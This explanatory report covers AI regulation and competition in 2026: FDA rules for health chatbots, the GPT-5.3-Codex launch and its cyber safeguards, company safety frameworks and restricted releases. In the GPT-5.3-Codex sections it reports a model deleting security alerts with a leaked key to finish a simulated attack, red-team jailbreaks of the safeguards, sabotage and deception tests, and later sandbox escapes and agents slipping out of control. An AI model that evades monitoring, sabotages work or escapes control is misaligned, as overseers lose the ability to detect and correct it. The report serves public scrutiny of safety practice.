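In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. If the maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require evidence before it goes on sale. The law exempts software for general wellness and some software that supports health professionals. The professional exemption doesn't cover advice given directly to patients, so the maker of a consumer chatbot has to rely on other grounds, such as the wellness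 exemption.

The FDA revised its guidance on both exemptions on 6 January, the day before OpenAI's launch. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI, though neither guidance document mentions AI. The FDA also skipped public comment, which was unusual for changes of this size. The timing does not show that OpenAI waited for the guidance.

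Lawyers read the revisions as relaxing the rules within limits. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA’s 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) advises makers of wellness products to avoid claims about specific diseases, and JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* warns that features suggesting time-critical use can still bring a product under FDA oversight. Advice on whether to go to hospital tonight is time-critical, so ChatGPT Health was close to falling under that oversight despite its disclaimer.

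In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper suggests stricter requirements for products that do more important medical work or act more independently. It also suggests a "competency assessment" before sale, loosely modelled on how doctors train, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use, according to the law firm Katten. Makers might also have to monitor the underlying general model after sale, which matters because companies update those models often. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that hundreds of comments had arrived by early November. The FDA's paper is not a rule, and MedTech Dive reported in September that no medical device on the US market used generative AI in a regulated way.

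The European Union also starts from the maker's intended purpose, which regulators judge from the label, the instructions and the advertising. Under its 2017 Medical Device Regulation, software intended to diagnose, monitor, predict or treat disease in individual patients counts as a medical device. If it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, it generally needs a certificate from an independent assessor before sale. Britain has separate rules that also depend on intended purpose. A general chatbot can answer medical questions and still fall outside all of these rules, although the same model could be covered if it were sold for assessing symptoms. This gives companies a reason to use a broad word such as "Health" and avoid specific medical claims.

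### The case for speed

People were asking chatbots about their health long before these launches. More than 40 million used ChatGPT for health information every day, according to an OpenAI report covered in Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). About 70% of health conversations take place outside clinic hours, Digital Health Insights reports, when the alternative may be a web search or nothing. Girish Nadkarni, the triage study's senior author, told Healthcare Brew that "the need for these tools is real". If a chatbot tuned for health gives even slightly better advice than a general one, delaying its launch leaves people with worse advice.

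The argument depends on who uses the new product. In an invented example, 1,000 people with emergencies ask an ordinary chatbot, which misses 20% of them, and another 500 call a nurse, who misses 5%, for a total of 225 missed emergencies. If the 1,000 chatbot users moved to a health chatbot that misses only 15%, and the other 500 still called the nurse, the total would fall to 175. But if all 500 callers also switched to the health chatbot because of its name, the total would still be 225.

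OpenAI's waiting list was a reasonable way to limit this risk, and it suggests that competition did not force the company to release the product to everyone at once. But a short delay for outside testing would have done users little harm, because they could still ask ordinary ChatGPT. Ramaswamy and colleagues collected all their responses between 9 and 11 January and submitted the study on 15 January, according to NDTV. A similar test before the launch could have exposed the faulty crisis banner.

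## GPT-5.3-Codex: a coding model, a rival's launch and a new law

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model specialised for programming, within minutes of Anthropic launching Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity risk, and the company limited some of its uses. Within days the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of leaving out other safeguards that its own safety framework required. A California law had made such frameworks binding five weeks before the launch.

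### Why companies compete for programmers

Coding agents write, run and correct software with little supervision. By early 2026 they had become one of the most profitable and competitive uses of AI, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI releases its answer to Claude Code, first AI model*. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, was popular enough with software engineers to support the company's revenue projections ahead of its stock-market listing.

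Oxford e-Research Centre's *MondAI Roundup* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Claude Code produced 4% of commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The projection for the end of 2026 was more than 20%. Commits are a crude measure, because one can be anything from a spelling fix to a whole feature, but 4% is a large share for a single product. OpenAI spent an estimated $10–20 million on a Super Bowl advertisement that promoted its Codex app instead of ChatGPT.

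A model that codes well also helps a company build its next model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, staff used early versions of the model to debug its own training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. A company that leads in coding may therefore earn more and develop new models faster, so companies have more reason to hurry with coding models than with models for health advice or video.

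### Two launches within minutes

OpenAI timed its announcement to coincide exactly with Anthropic's, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude*. The Oxford e-Research Centre says only that the two announcements came within minutes of each other. The timing was probably not a coincidence, but it doesn't show which company reacted to the other or whether either moved its launch.

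Neither company built its model in response to the other's launch. Apollo Research already had a version of Opus 4.6 in January, and red teams had been attacking the safeguards for OpenAI's model since December. Rivalry could still have influenced the choice of launch day, especially with the Super Bowl three days away.

A company can choose the minute of a launch without losing testing time, but refusing to postpone the date can shorten testing. Anthropic showed clearer signs of haste than OpenAI, because outside testers had so little time with Opus 4.6. OpenAI describes months of work on safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, and the dispute over that model was about which safeguards it needed.

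### The first "High" rating for cybersecurity

OpenAI's framework rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. A model could do this by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) identifies three skills that an attacker would need and uses one test for each:

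- **Finding advanced flaws.** On professional-level hacking puzzles, GPT-5.3-Codex matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.
- **Working consistently.** It exploited real flaws in web applications 90% of the time, compared with 87% for its predecessor.
- **Completing an attack.** It succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated computer networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach OpenAI's threshold on all three tests. The third test is lenient because a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model that succeeds only 5% of the time has a 56% chance of passing that scenario. In a separate test of multi-stage attacks by Irregular, an outside security company, GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges.

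OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model deserved a High rating, but applied the safeguards because it couldn't rule that out. This cautious decision restricted a product that OpenAI badly wanted programmers to adopt.

In one simulated network, the model set off too many alarms and the system stopped it from finishing. The model then found a key that the test's designers had accidentally left in a log, used it to enter the alarm system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. After staff fixed the mistake, the model kept trying similar methods without success.

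### What OpenAI held back

OpenAI combined several safeguards against people misusing the model:

- Staff trained it to help with ordinary security work but refuse harmful requests, such as stealing passwords.
- One automated monitor picked out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second judged whether they were dangerous. OpenAI sent some high-risk requests to GPT-5.2 instead.
- OpenAI tracked risky behaviour by account and could suspend or ban users.
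- People who often did high-risk security work had to verify their identity through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber.
- OpenAI delayed full access through its API, the service that lets software developers run a model automatically and at scale.

Despite these restrictions, the model was widely available. Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* that paying ChatGPT users got it on launch day. Anyone logged in could use its advanced hacking abilities by default, subject to monitoring. OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits to developers working on cyber defence.

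The monitors made many mistakes. On deliberately hard cases, the second monitor caught 89% of the risky responses, but only 24% of the responses it flagged were risky. OpenAI accepted the false alarms to catch more real dangers. Some programmers doing legitimate work would therefore get answers from GPT-5.2 until they verified their identity, though OpenAI predicted in *Cyber Safety*, a help page for Codex users, that this would affect very little traffic.

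Red teams spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that get past the safeguards on a range of forbidden requests, and found six. In a separate 2,151-hour campaign, testers found 132 cases that the monitor should have blocked but didn't. In about ten hours, the UK AI Security Institute developed a single message that worked on 78% of its test requests, given up to 200 tries at each.

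OpenAI decided not to delay the launch over the red teams' jailbreaks because it could still detect and ban people who used them. It said it would fix the gaps. With more time, it could have fixed them before the launch. It could also have repeated the red teams' attacks on the new model, since the teams had worked with GPT-5.2 models. But the institute's quick success suggests that testers would have kept finding new jailbreaks, so a few extra weeks would probably have made misuse harder without preventing it.

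### The dispute over OpenAI's framework

The Midas Project worried about a different danger, that the model itself might deceive people or sabotage their work. When OpenAI rates a model High for cybersecurity, its framework requires the company to tighten security, guard against misuse and help other organisations' defenders. Fortune explains that the company must also protect against the model behaving deceptively when staff use it heavily for internal research. OpenAI argued that this last requirement didn't yet apply.

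The table lists the main disagreements, as reported by Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. Long-range autonomy means the ability to work independently for long periods.

| Question | OpenAI | Critics |
|---|---|---|
| When must OpenAI protect against a misbehaving model? | When a High cybersecurity rating occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | Whenever a model has a High cybersecurity rating |
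| Was the framework's wording clear? | No, and OpenAI will clarify it | Yes, and if it wasn't, OpenAI should have clarified it before the launch |
| Did GPT-5.3-Codex have long-range autonomy? | No, according to substitute tests and expert judgement | OpenAI can't be sure, because an earlier model already led rankings of autonomous work |

OpenAI's reading makes some sense as a policy, since a model that can hack but soon loses track of its goal is less likely to carry out a long plan. But OpenAI offered this reading in the system card for the same model it exempted, writing that it had "recently realized" that its wording could give the impression that the safeguards applied regardless of autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI could have settled the matter by amending the framework first, which would have taken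 far less time than months of safety work.

The evidence on autonomy is harder to defend. OpenAI had no robust test or threshold for it, so it relied on substitutes such as Terminal-Bench, which measures how well an agent completes tasks through a computer's command line. On launch day, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.3-Codex had set an industry record on Terminal-Bench. A record doesn't prove long-range autonomy, and outsiders can't tell what score would because OpenAI published no threshold. The same system card says that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and reports that CAISI, the American government's testing centre, saw the model still making discoveries after tens of hours of analysis.

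OpenAI's reading mattered a great deal because the company lacked an adequate safeguard. It had been monitoring staff's use of its models for five months, but only after the fact, so the monitor couldn't stop a harmful action. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring would not be good enough for a formal report on the risks of internal use.

OpenAI's monitoring suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low tendency to misbehave, and Apollo found low but not zero rates of deception. When Apollo told the model to sabotage another model, however, it scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2, and outperformed human practitioners. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rely on a model being unable to do harm, as OpenAI's argument about autonomy partly did.

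OpenAI's staff were already using the model, so postponing the public launch would not have solved this problem. The company needed a better test of autonomy, or a monitor that could block actions.

### A legal duty to keep a voluntary promise

Before 2026, this argument would have been about a voluntary promise. SB 53 now requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids misleading statements about compliance. The duty applies to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026). These companies must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a risk assessment every three months or on another reasonable schedule, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes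 New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains.

The law lets companies largely decide what they promise. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, summarised it as requiring them to choose a safety plan, communicate honestly about it and change it as needed. He pointed out that this flexibility makes the alleged violation more embarrassing, but it also gives companies a reason to write vague or narrow frameworks. OpenAI's planned clarification would leave it with a narrower duty than critics thought it already had.

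Fines can reach $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Metaverse Law. That is at most a tenth of the estimated cost of OpenAI's Super Bowl advertisement. Several violations could cost a company millions, but a ruling on how strictly companies must follow their own wording would probably matter more than the fines.

OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with the law. In February the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, an incident that SB 53 did not require the company to report, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The attorney general's office then took public action over OpenAI's security practices, opening an investigation in September and later serving the company with a subpoena, as Duball reports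 in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

On 16 November Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards, breaking its own internal policies and putting "growth and rapid model development" ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

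An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI*). Like the Midas Project's complaint, the suit accuses OpenAI of breaking its own rules. But it centres on an attack that involved later, experimental models, so a ruling might not settle whether the February launch broke SB 53.

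Johnston raised his complaint again after the July attack, telling Fortune that the model involved clearly had long-range autonomy and asking where the safeguards were. The attack shows how quickly the missing safeguards became important, though it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier.

In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to make the law stricter. It wanted the law to require companies to monitor new models during training and testing, and said its own stronger safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A legal requirement would impose similar costs on its rivals. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the requirement could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he also thought the safeguards might be necessary.

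### A coding model with general risks

The label "coding model" describes GPT-5.3-Codex's market better than its dangers. Repairing software requires understanding how it fails, and attackers can use the same knowledge. GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model, also had considerable hacking skill, as the table shows.

| Test | GPT-5.2 Thinking (general) | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
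| OpenAI: simulated attacks completed | 7 of 11 | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Irregular: network attacks | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

The new coding model clearly led in OpenAI's test, completing 10 of the 11 scenarios that all three models attempted, compared with 7 for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. But the general model, GPT-5.2, did at least as well as the new model on each of Irregular's tests. Irregular ran GPT-5.2 with different supporting software, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, a rule that applied only to coding models would have missed a model with strong hacking abilities. GPT-5.2 was also the "less cyber-capable" model to which OpenAI was sending risky requests.

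Although GPT-5.3-Codex specialises in code, OpenAI still rated it High in biology and chemistry, as it had other recent models, and applied the same safeguards.

GPT-5.3-Codex already partly merged OpenAI's general and coding lines, combining the programming skill of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning and professional knowledge of GPT-5.2. OpenAI promoted it for "nearly anything" that professionals do on a computer. Anthropic was competing for the same customers with a general-purpose model. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) described both companies as pursuing a broader range of professional work.

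Less than three months later, and a week after Anthropic's latest launch, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, a general model, in both ChatGPT and Codex. It again delayed API access while it added cybersecurity safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). In July an OpenAI employee quoted in Willison (2026) discussed heavy demand for Codex after the release of GPT-5.6, another general model. Codex now seems to be mainly a product that runs OpenAI's general models. Competition did not keep a separate coding model at the front for long, even in the most contested specialised market. The hacking skills that had led OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.3-Codex were now in models sold for general use.

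## Safety policies that make exceptions for rivals

A company that writes its own safety framework can also decide when the rules stop applying. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a less careful competitor releases a dangerous model. Anthropic no longer promises to stop whenever it can't make a model safe enough, partly because its rivals might carry on. Both companies' reasons are worth considering, but if enough companies write such exceptions, one careless release could lead companies across the industry to weaken their safeguards.

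### OpenAI's conditions

The framework that OpenAI updated in April 2025 has a section on "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to what already exists. It concerns models with "High" or "Critical" abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. If another company releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that field, but only if it:

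- rigorously confirms that this has happened;
- judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI reasons that once a dangerous ability is available elsewhere, its own safeguards can prevent less harm. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic, said the company was signalling that nothing it says about safety is "carved in stone" (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI's conditions for making an exception are stricter than his remark suggests, but the company judges for itself whether it has met them, and it doesn't specify how much more protective than the rival it must be.

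Rivals can also influence a launch without this clause. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major launches, but none of the four conditions apply to this decision.

The April 2025 version is still in use. When OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework for legal compliance in May, it wrote that the older document "remains the foundation" of how the company manages the most serious risks.

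### What Anthropic promised before 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy committed the company to pause developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The commitment applied regardless of what other companies did.

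Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the policy had always included a warning that the company might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have taken those commitments as binding.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

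For AI that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends much more than it promises to do itself. To keep the risk low, it says a company with such a model should make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states couldn't use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic hasn't promised to make that argument for its own models, but it has promised ambitious security research, detailed records of its AI development, systematic checks of its models' behaviour and better internal attacks on its own safeguards.

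### Anthropic's reasons

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite:

- **Unclear test results.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The tests didn't show that the risk was high either. An extensive laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the end.
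- **Politics.** Governments had acted slowly on safety and had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth.
- **Limits on acting alone.** The highest safety levels might require defences that no single company could build. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which called its top standard of security "currently not possible".

The third reason doesn't fully explain the change, because Anthropic could have kept its promise by pausing even if it couldn't build the required defences. But the pause might have been long, and its rivals might have kept going. In that case, according to the policy, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it changed the promise before a rival had forced the choice.

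### What Anthropic still promises

An appendix to the policy lists commitments that depend on competitors. The last row below is the case that the other three leave out.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor at the same level has strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay as needed |
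| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor has weak or unknown safety measures | No commitment to delay |

Competition puts the most pressure on safety in the last situation. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. It showed that it could do so in November 2026, when it paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

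The policy also makes it harder for Anthropic to justify taking risks by pointing to rivals. If Anthropic finds that AI poses a high risk across the industry but goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, it must publish its analysis of competitors and explain how the comparison affected the decision. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the risk report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it.

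OpenAI and Anthropic treat missing evidence about rivals in opposite ways. OpenAI's ordinary requirements apply until it confirms that a rival has been careless, whereas Anthropic's commitments to delay apply only if it has good evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind. Companies often know little about each other's safeguards, so in practice OpenAI must still meet its ordinary requirements, while Anthropic is not committed to delay.

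The two commitments to delay may soon matter. They cover only "highly capable" models, those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research. One way to cross it is for AI to help double the pace of AI progress. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models, according to a filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). In the system card for its newest model, published a day earlier, Anthropic said it didn't think that model crossed the threshold.

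METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July crossed the threshold, though it agreed that their catastrophic risks were low. If Anthropic has to apply the appendix, it will struggle to show a clear lead while several companies' models are close in quality.

The current text is version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

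### Changes that companies don't point out

OpenAI and Anthropic both announced their exceptions for rivals, OpenAI in the blog post that accompanied its new framework and Anthropic in a long explanation of its rewrite. Many other changes are harder to spot. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, September 2026) measured how often companies disclose changes in their own announcements and changelogs.

Zhu collected 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. Zhu counted a change if it altered how a commitment would bind the company, for example by changing its scope or turning "must" into "may". The eight revisions that came with some explanation contained 392 such changes. For 64% of them, readers couldn't learn from the company's explanation what had changed and in which direction. For 30%, the company didn't mention even the general type of commitment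 involved.

Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. By the stricter measure of disclosure, companies did not disclose 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

The table shows recent revisions by five companies.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Undisclosed (strict) | Undisclosed (lenient) |
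|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first version to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account | No account |

One of Google DeepMind's thresholds originally referred to AI "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The company has since removed the number and replaced the dates with "historical rates", though its announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. As a result, outsiders can't easily tell when a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for automated research still specifies a doubling.

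Meta's revision, by contrast, made its policy stricter on balance, with 57 additions and slightly more commitments strengthened than weakened. But Zhu counts every commitment equally, so a company could drop its promise to pause, add several reporting duties and still look stricter overall.

The coding has weaknesses too. Claude models did the first pass and the reliability checks, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies studied. Zhu settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the changes independently. Two other Claude models checked a sample of 50 commitments and often classified full and partial disclosure differently. They still rated most changes as weakening commitments, so the direction is more certain than the exact percentage. Zhu doesn't claim that companies hid changes deliberately. Changelog writers may simply describe the new measures they are proud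 of.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing their frameworks. Zhu points out that a company can explain why it revised its framework without listing what it changed, and proposes requiring a full list. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of many revisions, but it didn't publish one for the February rewrite.

### The July 2026 safety grades

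Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that reviewers for the AI Safety Index said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts". The index is produced by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI.

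Anthropic still ranked first of the nine companies, with a C+, even though it had withdrawn its promise to pause more openly than any other company. It could do so because the index covers 37 indicators in six categories. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

Seven outside reviewers assigned the grades, mostly from public documents and press reports. The institute also sent the companies a survey, and five completed it. All three companies that failed were among the four that didn't respond, so their grades may partly reflect how little they disclosed. Several reviewers are prominent advocates of stronger action on AI risk. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies whose customers can download a model and add their own safeguards. The grades are informed opinions about companies'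 policies and openness, and don't measure how likely any model is to cause harm.

### One careless firm among three

As an invented example, suppose three firms, A, B and C, each serve a third of the market. A firm with full safeguards causes one serious incident a year, and a firm without them causes ten. A and B have each promised to keep full safeguards as long as both of their rivals do. Then C drops its safeguards, which releases A and B from their promises at the same time. If A and B both keep their safeguards anyway, the three firms cause 12 incidents a year in total. The total rises to 21 if one of them drops its safeguards and to 30 if both do.

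| What A and B do | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before C's change: full safeguards everywhere | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Keep full safeguards and stay in the market | 1 | 1 | 10 | 12 |
| Loosen safeguards, but stay safer than C | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Stop, and lose all their customers to C | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The last row gives Anthropic's case against stopping alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argues that a careful company can also improve safety at other companies, because they copy its safety methods and compete for staff who care about them. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety frameworks within months of its first one. A company that has left the market would have less of this influence.

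But the argument against stopping doesn't justify loosening safeguards. A and B do the least harm by staying in the market with full safeguards. Loosening them would be better only if full safeguards drove more than about 44% of A and B's customers to C. Stopping also looks better if fewer customers would switch. If A and B stopped and only a quarter of their customers moved to C, there would be 15 incidents, fewer than if A and B loosened their safeguards.

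The promises can fail even if C keeps its safeguards. If A wrongly believes that C has dropped them and loosens its own, B and C are then free to do the same, and the total rises from 3 to 15. OpenAI's requirement to confirm a rival's conduct guards against this, but Anthropic can be free of its commitment to delay merely because it lacks evidence. People in the race experiment also tended to choose the unsafe option after their rival had.

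OpenAI's condition about overall risk would rule out loosening in this example, because loosening adds eight incidents. The condition is easier to meet when the danger comes from malicious users. If A refuses to help someone with a cyberattack, that person can go to C, so A's safeguards may prevent little harm. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model that causes harm on its own. C's failure to monitor its models doesn't make A's models any less likely to escape A's control, so the risks add up. An exception for rivals is therefore much easier to defend for safeguards against misuse than for safeguards against a misbehaving model.

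With a common legal minimum, companies would not need to watch a rival. Anthropic concludes in its policy that outside bodies should probably decide which developers must prove their systems safe and whether their arguments are adequate. SB 53 doesn't go that far, because companies still write their own exceptions.

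## Restricted, cancelled and delayed releases in 2026

By mid-2026, companies were also holding models back. The US government pressed Anthropic and OpenAI to limit access to their strongest models, OpenAI cancelled a model a few days before the month it was due out, and Anthropic postponed training its next model. The leading companies were still only months apart, so any company that held back risked losing customers to a rival. Some of these steps slowed AI development much less than the announcements suggested.

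### Washington asks for smaller launches

Anthropic had to revoke customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a rare directive from the US Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Then, in June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios, citing a source familiar with the matter, said this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

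The source said the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that it was treating similarly capable models the same way. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model, but the administration was still working out how to run such tests. President Trump had signed an order that month telling agencies to set up a voluntary testing protocol, after weeks of political infighting over how strict it should be. The restriction therefore gave the government time to organise its own checks, which OpenAI could not have supplied by doing more testing itself.

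Altman told employees in a memo that a limited launch was "not our preferred long term model" and that he hoped to release GPT-5.6 a "couple of weeks later". An OpenAI employee discussed heavy demand for Codex after the model's release in July, so the preview lasted weeks rather than months.

The two restrictions came close together, so neither company could gain as much from the other's trouble. But they did not apply to developers outside the government's reach, including those in China, whose increasingly capable models anyone can download. A long preview of an American model would have given these developers more time to catch up.

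### What a limited preview buys

A preview lets a company announce a model, sell it to some customers and see how it behaves in real work while testers keep looking for problems before the public release. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5.3-Codex when it delayed full access for software developers.

Previewing a model that is good at hacking also lets the chosen customers fix their own software before attackers have the same tool. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview for this purpose through its Project Glasswing programme. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, roughly ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6.

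Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, try to calculate how long such a preview should last. They use a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the others respond to it. The AI company moves first by choosing how many weeks defenders will have the new model before everyone else. It can also release the model to everybody at once or withhold it from everybody. A defender and an attacker then race over the same software flaws:

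- The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then install the patch gradually over nine weeks.
- The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, which is a working method of attack. Once a patch is out, the attacker can work backwards from it instead.
- An attacker with an exploit does damage every week, but less as more users install the patch.

Each side attempts one step a week and is more likely to succeed with a better model. The table shows the weekly chances of success that Landolt and colleagues use for two of Anthropic's models.

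| Step | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw (either side) | 22% | 31% |
| Write an exploit | 14% | 26% |
| Write a patch | 24% | 31% |
| Test a patch | 29% | 37% |

A step with a chance *q* of success each week takes 1/*q* weeks on average. An attacker with Mythos Preview therefore needs an average of 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks, to find a flaw and write an exploit. The next table uses the same calculation for a single flaw. It ignores the possibility that attackers work backwards from a patch, and assumes that anyone without Mythos Preview uses Opus 4.6.

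| Who has Mythos Preview | Defender ships a patch after | Attacker has an exploit after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Both sides | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Defender only | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

Giving the new AI model to both attackers and defenders speeds both up, but it increases the attackers' lead from about 1.5 weeks to 3.1. If only defenders get it, they lead by 1.5 weeks. Most users still won't have installed the patch by the time attackers catch up, so the best defender-only preview in the mathematical model lasts much longer than it takes to write a patch.

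Landolt and colleagues calculated that, with two flaws to fix at once, the best preview of Mythos would last 24 weeks and make attacks about a fifth less frequent than an immediate public release. With one flaw, the median length was 12 weeks. When they varied their estimates at random and repeated the calculation for four successive pairs of models, a preview of some length was the best choice in 80–95% of the runs, depending on the pair.

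These lengths far exceed the couple of weeks Altman hoped for. In the model, a defender needs at least four weeks to complete the four steps, so a two-week preview would end before anyone had shipped a patch. Real software companies can move faster than one step a week, and Landolt and colleagues warn that their conversion of rounds into calendar time is approximate.

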